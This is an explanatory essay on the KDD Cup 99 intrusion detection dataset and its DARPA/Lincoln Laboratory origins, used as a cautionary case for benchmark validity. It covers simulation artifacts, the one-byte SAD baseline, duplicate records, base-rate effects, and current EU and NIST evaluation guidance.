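# KDD Cup 99 as a Cautionary Case for the Validity of AI Benchmarks

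## What KDD Cup 99 was and what makes a benchmark valid

KDD Cup 99 is a dataset of computer network connections, each labelled as normal or as a particular kind of attack. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (1999) prepared it, as *KDD Cup 1999 Data*, for a contest held alongside that year's KDD conference on knowledge discovery and data mining. It then became a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks or data, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. Detectors scored about 98% on research data, yet few organisations deployed them. The question of why such high scores meant so little is one of validity, and it applies equally to the benchmarks people now use to judge the abilities and safety of AI models.

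### Two ways to detect an intrusion

An intrusion detection system is a program that watches a computer or network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. A signature detector compares traffic against a list of patterns, such as particular strings of bytes, that its makers wrote by studying known attacks. It misses any attack for which nobody has written a pattern.

An anomaly detector learns a model of normal behaviour from a stretch of ordinary activity and flags whatever departs from it, such as a secretary's account that starts compiling C programs at three in the morning. In principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also raises false alarms, because legitimate users sometimes do unusual things. It depends on its training data much more than a signature detector does. If the "normal" traffic in a dataset differs from the normal traffic on a real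 network, the detector's model of normal behaviour will be wrong for that network.

### From a simulated air base to a data-mining contest

In 1998 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a test of intrusion detection systems, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed and ran. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues credit DARPA's yearly speech recognition tests with focusing researchers on hard problems, giving them common data and making it easier for newcomers to enter the field, and they wanted the same for intrusion detection. Before this test, researchers had mostly tested one system at a time on a few attacks, or relied on confidential exercises whose data nobody else could use.

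The Lincoln team wanted to drive improvement in the participating systems and to measure how good current systems were. A shared corpus can serve the first aim reasonably well as long as better methods tend to score better on it. The second aim also requires traffic that resembles what the detectors will process in use.

The team could not use real traffic because recording a working network would have exposed private information, and launching attacks on the network could have damaged it. They also considered removing private material from recorded traffic and inserting attacks afterwards, but somebody would have had to check every email, file transfer and web session, and inserting the attacks could have left traces in the data.

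The team built a private network and generated traffic like that between a small Air Force base and the Internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, and a few real machines simulated thousands. The team composed some of the emails from word-pair statistics drawn from roughly 10,000 real messages and took others from public mailing lists. Human actors performed tasks too complex to automate. Lippmann and colleagues state that the mix of services and its variation over the day were similar to those on Air Force bases, but nobody showed that the traffic as a whole was realistic.

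Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then ran them on two further weeks without labels. Each system was scored on how many attacks it detected at each level of false alarms. False alarms mattered because, according to Lippmann and colleagues, analysts can no longer trust the alerts once there are hundreds of false ones a day. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of attacks of types that had appeared in the training data, but missed roughly half of the attacks of new types. The team concluded that researchers should work on detecting new attacks instead of extending lists of rules.

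KDD Cup 99 is a processed version of this 1998 traffic. According to the contest's task description, UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the seven training weeks yielded about five million connection records and the two test weeks around two million. A connection is a sequence of packets between two addresses with a definite start and end. The training records contain 24 attack types, and the test records include 14 others not found in training, which the organisers thought made the task more realistic. The attacks fall into four groups: floods and malformed packets that knock a service out, scans for weak points, break-ins by outsiders without an account, and ordinary users seizing administrator rights.

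Contestants worked with connection records rather than raw packets. Fraunhofer FKIE's *KDD Cup 1999* describes each record as having 41 features and a label. Some features are basic facts about the connection, such as its duration, the network service and the number of bytes sent each way. Others count suspicious events inside it, such as failed logins. A further group describes other recent connections, such as how many went to the same machine in the past two seconds and what share of those ended in errors. These features help detect floods and scans, which produce many connections in quick succession. They help much less with a break-in, which normally takes a single connection and is hidden in its content.

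Despite its name, KDD Cup 99 comes from the traffic of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 evaluation. The laboratory ran a second evaluation in 1999 and generated its traffic by the same method, but that traffic is a separate dataset, and *DARPA Intrusion Detection Data Sets* lists the two apart. A defect found in the 1999 traffic therefore bears on KDD Cup 99 only indirectly. Copies of the data also do not always state that the traffic was simulated. The SCI2S research group at the University of Granada distributes a 10% subset as *KDD Cup 1999 data set*. It gives the origin of the 494,020 records as "Real World" and does not mention that scripts simulated the secretaries in the traffic.

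### What validity means

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the data. A high score on KDD Cup 99 might well support the conclusion that a program separates the dataset's simulated attacks from its simulated background traffic, but give almost no support to the conclusion that the program will protect a hospital's network.

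Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability or property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers measure things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for AI evaluation, uses the example of olympiad mathematics, where the question is whether the problems capture all the components of reasoning and nothing else. A test can fail by missing some of the components or by measuring something else as well. In intrusion detection, a score that a program earns almost entirely by spotting floods has poor construct validity as a measure of "detecting intrusions", because the quiet break-ins hardly count towards it. The framework also lists discriminant validity, which is whether a test of one property gives results distinct from tests of other properties.

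Internal validity is whether a result comes from the cause claimed for it and not from a flaw in the test. If one detector beats another only because its training data included the test records, the comparison lacks internal validity. External validity is whether a result holds outside the test, in the conditions that matter. If a detector raises ten false alarms a day on the simulated base but a thousand a day at a university, the test result lacks external validity, however carefully the detector's makers ran the test.

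An artifact is a regularity in test data that comes from how the data were made and not from the phenomenon under test. A shortcut is a way of scoring well that uses an artifact or a scoring flaw instead of the intended ability. Some of the Lincoln team's attacks used X-windows, a system for showing a program's graphical display on another machine. If the simulated staff had never used it, a detector could have flagged every X-windows session and got credit for those attacks without recognising them. To prevent this, the team had some normal users generate X-windows traffic too.

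The precaution also shows how hard the problem is, since it works only for artifacts that somebody thinks of in advance.

### Official definitions of a valid evaluation

Two of these ideas now appear in European AI regulation almost word for word. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to evaluating their models with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This commitment is in the safety and security chapter, which, according to the Commission, applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Under the Code, internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of methodological shortcomings. A company may show this by using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training and reducing spurious correlation, which is much of the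 problem that artifacts cause. External validity means that results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company may show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world.

Lincoln Laboratory would have met the reproducibility requirement easily, since anybody could download the data and repeat the experiment. Documenting how the simulated base differed from a real one would have been much harder, but it would have helped later users most. The Code's three requirements do not include construct validity. Lighter-touch evaluations during development, such as automated tests, are exempt from the standard.

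The Code also gives benchmark scores some legal weight. A company may skip independent outside evaluation if its model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, and one condition is that the model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If those benchmarks measure the wrong thing, the scores do little to justify the exemption.

In the United States the guidance is voluntary and less settled. The standards agency NIST published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST asks evaluators to define their objective before they choose a benchmark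 and to qualify their claims, and it treats external validity as one principle of test design. The comment's signatories approve of this structure but think accuracy alone is not enough to measure. They ran 14 models five times on each task and found that between early 2024 and late 2025 accuracy rose steadily while reliability, which includes whether a model behaves the same way on a repeat run, barely improved. A single run would not show, for example, that an agent succeeds on a task only 70% of the time.

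In July 2026, the international network of government AI institutes issued its own best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), which covers how to run automated evaluations but places the interpretation of their results out of scope. That choice is defensible, but it leaves out the step where KDD Cup 99 caused harm, when people drew conclusions about real networks from benchmark scores.

### How often benchmark designers check

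The best evidence on current benchmarking practice comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 papers, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

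Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones counted as evidence. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% consisted only of constructed tasks. Only 31.2% of the papers compared results with a more realistic setting, the most direct check on external validity.

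Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model answers 71 of 100 questions correctly and another 68. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error on each score is between four and five points, so the three-point lead could easily be luck. Leaving out these checks matters more when scores are close together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores are too close for the test to separate them well. NIST AI 800-3 (2026) presents a better statistical approach and demonstrates it on 22 models and three common benchmarks.

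Bean and colleagues' percentages are somewhat imprecise. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers also stop at 2024 and come from academic conferences, so the review is weak evidence about the tests that AI companies and government institutes run in-house. Even with a generous allowance for error, though, most benchmark papers rank models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance.

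### Four faults to look for

KDD Cup 99 had four faults. A benchmark can have any one of them without the others, so each needs a separate check in other benchmarks.

1. Synthetic data stand in for real conditions, and nobody shows that the two are alike.
2. Artifacts in the data reward shortcuts, so that a system can score well without the intended ability.
3. Researchers go on using the benchmark after others have pointed out its defects, which for KDD Cup 99 included the large number of duplicate records that Fraunhofer FKIE describes.
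4. Scores do not carry over to practice.

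## The simulated network traffic and the one-byte detector

Lincoln Laboratory simulated traffic instead of recording it mainly to protect privacy, but real traffic also contains attacks that nobody has labelled. For *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) recorded traffic over ten weeks at the main server of their computer science department at the Florida Institute of Technology. Although the server was behind a firewall, they found 33 suspicious web requests, one of them a probe for a back door that the Code Red worm leaves on infected machines. An anomaly detector trained on such a recording learns the attacks as normal behaviour, and testers who overlook an attack will count a correct alarm about it as a false one. In a simulation, the experimenters launch every attack themselves, so they know when each one began and which machine it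 hit.

### What Lincoln Laboratory matched to a real base

For its second evaluation, in 1999, the laboratory reused the previous year's simulated base and added a Windows NT machine, attacks from inside the base and more attacks disguised as normal use. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) lists ten characteristics of the traffic that the team matched to measurements from one Air Force base in early 1998. These include the number of connections per day, the number for each main service, how traffic varied in 15-minute intervals, the commands people typed in remote sessions and how often they mistyped their passwords. Scripts drove ordinary programs such as the Netscape browser, and the operating system's own networking code produced the packets, so the team did not have to imitate the low-level exchanges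 between machines.

The team also chose how often suspicious keywords occurred in mail, remote sessions and file transfers so that the simulated traffic would cause false alarms at about the rate that ASIM, the Air Force's own keyword detector, had produced in real use in 1998. This is reasonable evidence that the traffic suits tests of detectors that work like ASIM, but it doesn't support testing an anomaly detector that looks at, say, which outside machines contact the base, because none of the ten characteristics concerns that.

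Lippmann and colleagues warned that false alarm rates measured on their traffic might not match those at any real site. They described the traffic as low in volume, with a steady mix, and planned to check a few of the best systems on live traffic.

### McHugh's objections

In November 2000, John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the published record of the evaluations, mainly the 1998 one, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. His most serious objection concerned false alarms, which come entirely from the background traffic, since an alarm about an attack is correct. Half of what the evaluation measured therefore depends on whether detectors react to simulated background traffic as they would to real traffic, and McHugh found no analysis or experiment there showing that they do.

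Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, which network researchers call "crud". Machines send storms of packets that close connections, split up packets marked as not to be split, and resend data that differs from the original. Badly written PC software sets off floods of packets that look just like a denial-of-service attack. As far as McHugh could tell, Lincoln Laboratory had not considered including any of this in the simulated background traffic. A detector tested without crud will look much more precise than it is.

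The laboratory had one partial answer. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that a network detector used by the Air Force had false alarm rates similar to those of a keyword matcher the laboratory ran as a reference in 1998. Like the ASIM tuning, this comparison covers little beyond keyword matching.

McHugh also found that traffic on four sampled days of the 1998 training data averaged 8.8, 9.9, 34.0 and 51.4 kilobits per second, which seemed surprisingly low for a site with hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits per second. Lippmann and colleagues give 411 megabytes a day for the 1999 traffic, or roughly 40 kilobits per second, and state that such rates were representative of Air Force data in 1998. The volume could be realistic for one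 small base and still be a poor guide to most other networks.

The volume matters because the laboratory reported false alarms per day, and a detector that examines more traffic in a day will usually raise more of them. McHugh pointed out that anyone could give a detector any false alarm rate by changing only the timestamps on the data. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, a detector that raises ten a day at 40 kilobits per second would raise about 125 a day in the Portland building. McHugh estimated that false alarms would increase ten- to hundredfold on networks that carry megabits per second.

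The per-day count came from speech research, the Lincoln team's background. McHugh traced it to word spotting (picking out particular words in recorded speech) and asked Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in the field, how it had started. Moshier recalled that a military customer thought an operator could handle only a certain rate of alarms, so the figure was based on the operator's capacity rather than the incoming speech. People speak at roughly similar speeds, but traffic varies enormously from one network to another, and nobody had checked whether the measure still worked for network data.

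A false-alarm percentage would avoid the problem of volume, but it needs a denominator. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% false alarms without specifying what the 0.1% was a percentage of. If one detector classifies individual packets and another classifies whole sessions, the same number of false alarms gives very different percentages.

The proportions of the attacks raised a similar question. Across the 1998 training and test data there were 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights, 34 break-ins by outsiders, 99 attacks meant to knock a service out and 64 scans for weak points. McHugh called this mix "surely unrealistic", because scans were by far the most common attacks that sites reported. The mix has a large effect on any overall detection rate. A detector that catches 90% of scans and 10% of everything else would catch about 26% of attacks on the Lincoln mix, but 82%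 on a network where nine attacks in ten are scans.

The choice of targets also allowed an easy shortcut. In the 1998 test, 45 attacks targeted a machine called Pascal and 28 targeted one called Marx, while most of the simulated machines received nothing worse than a scan. An entrant who noticed this in the training data could have set a detector to ignore every machine except the few real targets, which would have reduced false alarms with no drawback. McHugh did not accuse anybody of doing this, but noted that it would have been very easy and apparently within the rules.

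McHugh's answer to whether all this affected the results was "Perhaps and perhaps not." Experimenters in many fields use artificial settings, often for good reasons, but they must then show that the setting did not affect the outcome. The usual way to show this is a small pilot study, and McHugh found no sign of one. This work belongs with the people who built the setting, who can do it most easily because they know its details. The same principle applies to the simulated networks on which evaluators now test the hacking skills of AI models.

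McHugh deliberately relied on published documents, so some of the gaps may have been in the write-up and not in the work. McHugh also accepted the evaluations' main finding, that detectors were very poor at catching new attacks, since it hardly depends on the background traffic. The critique suggested that more money for validation and pilot studies might have prevented many of the faults. Its main limitation is that it listed ways the data could mislead without showing that they had misled anyone, which a later experiment did show.

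### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan built several anomaly detectors and tested them on the 1999 data. When they examined why the detectors had raised each correct alarm, some of the reasons made no sense. One detector, PHAD, caught many attacks because of the time-to-live value in their packets, a counter that drops by one at each router so that a packet caught in a loop eventually expires. The value was one lower in the hostile packets than in the background traffic, a difference that has nothing to do with what an attack does. Other detectors caught attacks on public web and mail servers because the attacker's address was new, although public servers should expect new visitors.

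To find out how well a detector could do by exploiting such accidents, they wrote one that "could not possibly work". They called it SAD, for Simple Anomaly Detector. It reads one byte, which the user picks beforehand, from each packet sent to open a connection to a machine on the base. During training, SAD records which of the byte's 256 possible values occur. During testing, it raises an alarm when the byte has a value that never occurred in training, unless another such value appeared in the past 60 seconds. SAD doesn't count how often a value occurs or use the content of the connection.

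The 1999 data suited this design because, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the first and third training weeks contain no attacks, so that anomaly detectors can learn normal behaviour from them. Mahoney and Chan trained SAD on the first week, tested it on the second, which has 43 labelled attacks, and kept every one-byte version that detected at least one attack for every ten false alarms. They then trained these versions on the third week and ran them on the two test weeks. Of the 201 attacks in the test weeks, 177 left traces in the traffic recorded inside the base.

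The best version of the detector read only the third byte of the source address, the address a packet claims to come from. Network addresses at the time had four bytes, usually written as four numbers separated by dots. This version found 79 of the 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms in the whole test. The 1999 rules allowed 100 false alarms, ten for each day, and within that limit the four best entrants had found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. The two strongest rule-based systems, which used both network traffic and the audit logs of individual machines, found 85 of 169 and 81 of 173, only six and two more attacks than the one-byte detector.

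Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic from their department's server with an equal number of hours of simulated traffic, 146 for training and 197 for testing. They shifted the timestamps of the real traffic so that the server seemed to be part of the simulated base. The version of the detector that had found 79 attacks in the simulated traffic found none in the mixed traffic.

| Byte that SAD reads | Attacks found (false alarms), simulated traffic | Attacks found (false alarms), real traffic mixed in |
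|---|---|---|
| Source address, first byte | 64 (41) | 4 (0) |
| Source address, second byte | 67 (42) | 0 (0) |
| Source address, third byte | 79 (43) | 0 (0) |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 (16) | 0 (0) |
| Time-to-live | 24 (4) | 5 (43) |
| Window size, high byte | 15 (2) | 7 (112) |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 (0) | 4 (1,664) |

It makes sense that four attacks remain in the first row. They are instances of Neptune, a flood that forges its source addresses, and the forged addresses began with numbers that were unassigned at the time. No legitimate packet should carry such an address on a simulated or real network.

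SAD is an example of a trivial baseline, a deliberately simple method that testers run to find out how high a score is possible without the intended ability. If a program that clearly lacks the ability scores as well as the serious entrants, the score alone is no evidence that the entrants have it. A trivial baseline that does badly rules out only the shortcut it uses. SAD's result does not show that the rule-based systems of 1999 owed their scores to source addresses. They may well have detected attacks by recognising them, but this cannot be determined from their overall scores.

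Lincoln Laboratory had also run a baseline, the keyword matcher from 1998, which it described as typical of commercial products. McHugh objected that nobody had tested an actual commercial product and that beating a weak stand-in proved little. The keyword matcher was used to show how far the research systems had advanced, not to check the test itself, as a trivial baseline does. Such a check would have been easy in 1999. Entrants had the weeks of training data from the middle of May, and the test data did not go out until late September. The training data were enough to show that a single byte of the source address separated attacks from background.

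### Where the regularities came from

In the attack-free weeks of the simulation, only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the base, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. The real server received connections from 24,924 addresses, 53% of which first appeared in the second half of the recording. Once SAD had seen the 29 simulated addresses, nearly any new address belonged to an attacker, whereas a new address on the real server usually belonged to someone reading a web page.

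| Feature of the traffic | Different values, simulation | Different values, real server |
|---|---|---|
| Outside addresses that opened connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live | 9 | 177 |
| Window size in opening packets | 7 | 523 |
| First four option bytes in opening packets | 1 | 103 |
| Names of browsers and crawlers in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Versions of the secure login program SSH | 1 | 32 |

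The real recording had 860 times as many addresses as the simulation but only about four times as many opening packets (about 210,000 against 51,000). Its larger size would explain somewhat more variety, but not that much. The number of different values tended to level off early in the simulation but kept climbing on the real server, so a longer simulation of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

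The comparison also confirmed McHugh's suspicion about crud. The real traffic contained fragmented packets, bad checksums (values a receiver uses to detect errors) and reserved fields filled with junk. Some web requests contained misspelled keywords, such as "Connnection" with three n's. The simulated traffic had none of this, so a mistake in simulating one attack made it stand out. A smurf attack floods a victim with replies from third-party machines, and the laboratory's imitation of it produced packets with bad checksums. On a real network, the replies would have had good checksums, and a few ordinary packets would have had bad ones.

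The time-to-live values had a different origin. In 1999 the laboratory ran nearly all attacks from a dedicated machine and recorded the traffic to and from it. Lippmann and colleagues explain that this made it easier to verify each attack and collect its packets. Special software changed the network routes whenever the machine took on a new address. Mahoney and Chan think the values were off by one because an attack and a harmless session could have the same address but come from different physical machines. If they are right, using a dedicated machine made the labels more reliable but also gave the attacks a distinguishing feature. The machine seems to have been new in 1999, so the 1998 traffic may not have this feature.

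### What happened to complete detectors

SAD is a toy, so it matters more how much real detectors had relied on the same regularities. Mahoney and Chan retested SPADE, an add-on to the free intrusion detector Snort, and four detectors of their own for which they had already published results.

Their own detectors are especially sensitive to a lack of variety. They give a new value the score tn/r, where t is the time since the last new value, n is the number of training examples and r is the number of different values among them. This is sensible, because a new value is more surprising in a field that has taken only two values in a million packets than in one that has taken half a million. For whole source addresses, n/r is about 1,750 in the simulated traffic and about 8 on the real server, so with t held equal the same unfamiliar visitor would score about 200 times higher in the simulation.

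Mixing real traffic into the simulated traffic corrects its lack of variety without anyone having to list the artifacts. The mixture contains every value found in either set, so its number of distinct values lies between the size of the larger set and the sum of the two sizes. For source addresses, the range is 24,924 to 24,953. When the real set is far bigger, the mixture has practically the same variety as real traffic, so the simulated background can stay, along with the labelled attacks.

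The method fails where there is no real traffic of the relevant kind. The department's server handled no telnet sessions and very little unencrypted file transfer, so Mahoney and Chan removed the rules for these from some of their detectors. Without such adjustments, a detector could learn the simulated and real traffic as two separate networks and keep using the artifacts in the simulated one. The server also had only one address, whereas 16 addresses on the simulated base received traffic, so Mahoney and Chan could not test whether the destination addresses were an artifact.

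They also had to decide which detections were legitimate, meaning that the feature that triggered the alarm was related to what the attack does. An unfamiliar source address counted as a legitimate reason to flag an attack that forges addresses or an attack on a service that requires an account, but not an attack on a public web server. The table shows the results for the same 177 attacks. The limit is 100 false alarms for every detector except SPADE, whose counts match those the paper gives for a limit of 200.

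| Detector | Detections, simulated traffic | Judged legitimate | Detections, mixed traffic | Judged legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 61 (48%) | 41 | 27 (66%) |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 (56%) | 30 | 25 (83%) |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 (61%) | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 (34%) | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| SPADE | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 | 1 (100%) |

NETAD's detection rate fell from 72% of the attacks to 23%. On the simulated traffic it had scored far above the best 1999 entrants, though its developers had the advantage of working with the test data after its release. PHAD would have fallen further if Mahoney and Chan had not already removed its time-to-live check, which they knew relied on an artifact.

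The share of legitimate detections rose for every detector, as expected if mixing removes artifacts, but the number of legitimate detections fell. NETAD lost 34 of its 61, and LERAD lost 24 of its 49. On the simulated traffic, 26 of LERAD's detections relied on source addresses, and only 8 of those were legitimate. On the mixed traffic, none relied on them. But LERAD's legitimate detections based on the content of connections also fell, from 22 to 8. LERAD drops any rule that raises a false alarm in the last part of its training data, and with real traffic mixed in it had to drop about half its rules instead of 10 to 20%. Some of the lost detections had therefore relied on artifacts of the simulation, while others were genuine but depended on a network quiet enough for the detector to keep a sensitive rule.

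### How much weight the experiment can bear

All these figures come from the technical report that Mahoney and Chan issued through their university on 27 January 2003. A conference version has the same title.

The choice of the third byte looks like cherry-picking, since Mahoney and Chan singled it out after seeing the test results. How much this matters depends on how one would have chosen a byte in advance. In the trial on the first two weeks, the time-to-live byte detected the most attacks, 25 of 43, but with 36 false alarms. In the test, it detected only 24 of 177 attacks, or 14%. The fourth byte of the source address came next in the trial, with 17 attacks and 14 false alarms, and it detected 71 of the test attacks, or 40%, with 16 false alarms. Each of the four source address bytes detected at least 36% of the test attacks, so the result holds for the source address in general, not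 just its third byte.

A more serious weakness is that the real traffic came from one server in one university department, and mostly from late 2002. Some of the extra variety may reflect three more years of new software, or differences between a public web server and an office network. Mahoney and Chan accept that they cannot generalise to other environments. Even so, a server open to the Internet is unlikely to receive traffic from only 29 outside addresses in two weeks. The direction of the drop from 128 to 41 is much more certain than its size, which might well differ with another source of real traffic or a mixture other than half and half.

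The real traffic also contained attacks, such as the 33 suspicious requests. By learning some of these as normal, the detectors may have missed similar attacks in the test, so the mixed results are, if anything, slightly too low. Mahoney and Chan judged the legitimacy of detections by guidelines they call somewhat subjective. For example, they accepted an unusual destination port as a legitimate reason to flag an attack on a single port, but admitted that this is debatable. Stricter or looser judgements would change the percentages but not the number of detections.

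The experiment covers only network traffic. The 1999 data also include audit logs and nightly file listings from the target machines. Real computers running real software produced these, so they may be free of such artifacts. The criticism therefore does not apply to detectors that used them, such as the one that found 15 of its 27 attacks by examining the Solaris machine's files. It also largely does not apply to signature detectors, because searching for a known string of bytes does not depend on how many unfamiliar hosts contact the network.

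Mahoney and Chan tested only the traffic recorded inside the base in 1999. They believe the 1998 traffic has the same problem, because the laboratory generated it by the same method, but they did not check. Even if it does, it is unclear whether any of the problem carried over to the 41 features of KDD Cup 99.

Their remedy of mixing in private traffic makes the test more realistic but harder to repeat. With the public data alone, anyone could repeat an experiment exactly. They could not release the real traffic for privacy reasons, so other researchers can download the simulated part of the mixture but have to supply the real part themselves, and will get somewhat different numbers.

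## KDD Cup 99's high scores and the detectors that were not deployed

Many researchers assumed that the artifacts Mahoney and Chan had found were also in KDD Cup 99. Brugger (2007), in a letter to the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets titled *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, wrote that the time-to-live artifact had convinced most network security researchers that the DARPA dataset, "and by extension" KDD Cup 99, was fundamentally broken.

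KDD Cup 99 cannot contain that artifact. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee et al., 2009) points out that none of the data set's 41 features relates to the weaknesses Mahoney and Chan had found. The conversion into connection records also removed each connection's start time and both machines' addresses and ports (Al Tobi and Duncan, 2018, *KDD 1999 generation faults*), so the one-byte detector would have had no input.

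McHugh's objection still applies after the conversion. The normal records still describe simulated staff, and no processing could add the odd but harmless traffic that the simulation lacked. KDD Cup 99 also has defects of its own, which do more to explain its high scores. Tavallaee and colleagues found the main ones while trying to explain why few commercial products used anomaly detection, and why practitioners thought it immature, when researchers had reported methods that caught 98% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%.

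### Repeated records

Tavallaee and colleagues deleted every record that exactly repeated another and counted what remained.

| Part of KDD Cup 99 | Records | Distinct records | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.3% |
| Training set, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.4% |
| Test set, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.3% |
| Test set, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.9% |

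Duplicates made up 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records, and around 95% of the duplicates were attacks. A trivial baseline that labels every record an attack is therefore correct on 250,436 of the 311,027 records in the original test set (80.5%), but on only 29,378 of the 77,289 that remain without duplicates (38.0%). A detector with 90% accuracy on the original test set is less than ten points ahead of this baseline, which flags every harmless connection.

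Most of the repetition comes from the smurf attack, the flood of replies from third-party machines. Al Tobi and Duncan compared the KDD training set with the lists of attacks that Lincoln Laboratory supplied with the 1998 traffic. The lists contain 250,133 smurf connections, while the training set contains 2,807,886 smurf records, more than eleven times as many. This is probably because the conversion counted every packet of ICMP, the protocol that carries these replies, as a separate connection. For other protocols, it counted a whole exchange of packets as one connection.

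Smurf and Neptune, the flood with forged source addresses, together make up 79% of the training records. Out of 4,898,431 records, Al Tobi and Duncan's table lists 1,126 break-ins by outsiders and 52 cases of users seizing administrator rights. Tavallaee and colleagues consider these attacks the most harmful, but a detector that missed all of them would lose only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy.

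Al Tobi and Duncan object to the way Tavallaee and colleagues removed duplicates. Scripts generated much of the traffic, so two records with the same 41 values may describe separate connections between different machines at different times, and the dataset omits the details that would distinguish them. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the records are redundant, but it makes little difference to the test. An ordinary trained classifier receives only the 41 values, so it gives identical records the same answer. If it labels one smurf record correctly, a hundred thousand copies of that record raise its score without testing it any further.

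The conversion had other faults. Al Tobi and Duncan found that it kept every connection for some attacks but only 2.5% of those for the "ping of death", a malformed-packet attack. One of the 41 features is zero in every record. Al Tobi and Duncan also cite Bouzida, who found 8,054 normal connections identical to records of an attack called snmpgetattack, so no classifier that uses these features could tell them apart. The scripts that produced the dataset were never public, so researchers could not easily check any of this.

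### Why simple programs scored 98%

Tavallaee and colleagues also measured how hard the records were to classify. They used seven standard learning methods from the free software package Weka, including decision trees, a neural network and naive Bayes, with default settings. They trained each method once on each of three random samples of 50,000 training records. The 21 classifiers then labelled every record in the training and test sets.

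All 21 classifiers correctly labeled the same 97.97% of the training records and 86.64% of the test records, so even the worst classifier scored at least that well. Many papers had drawn both their training and their test data from the KDD training set. On such a test, an untuned classifier trained on 1% of the data gets roughly 98% accuracy.

This 98% is accuracy, the share of all records labelled correctly, whereas the 98% that Tavallaee and colleagues set out to explain is the share of attacks caught. The two measures are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal on this dataset, which has four attack records for every normal one. For example, a detector that catches 98% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of normal records has an accuracy of 98.2%.

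Scores on the official test set varied a little more, but they still fell between about 86% and 100%. Elkan's *KDD-CUP-99 Results* (1999) reported that the contest received 24 entries and mentioned a quality problem with the test data labels. *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* ranked entries by the average cost of their errors and reported that the difference between the best three was only marginally significant.

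The test was easy even without its duplicate records. All 21 classifiers were still right on 93.8% of the distinct training records and 83.4% of the distinct test records. Removing duplicates lowers the score of a program that always answers "attack", but ordinary methods still do well.

The duplicates could also lower a detector's score. When Tavallaee and colleagues retrained their methods on a cleaned training set, a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, scored only 65.01% on the original test set. They traced much of the loss to one very frequent record that it misclassified, because every copy in the test set counted as a separate error.

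### How often an alarm is right

Accuracy does not tell the person who has to read the alarms how many of them are real. That depends on the base rate, the share of all events that really are attacks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out in the year of the KDD contest, using Bayes' rule. Let p be the base rate, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate. Real alarms then make up a share pd of all events and false ones a share (1 − p)f, so the share of alarms that are right is

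pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

In the KDD training data, 80% of records are attacks. A detector that catches 98% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of normal records would raise correct alarms on 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% of all records and false alarms on 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2%, so 99.7% of its alarms would be correct. That percentage would be much lower for the same detector on a network where attacks are rare.

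| Share of events that are attacks | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 80% (KDD training data) | 99.7% |
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, a network with a million events a day has ten attack events. The detector catches nearly all of them but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

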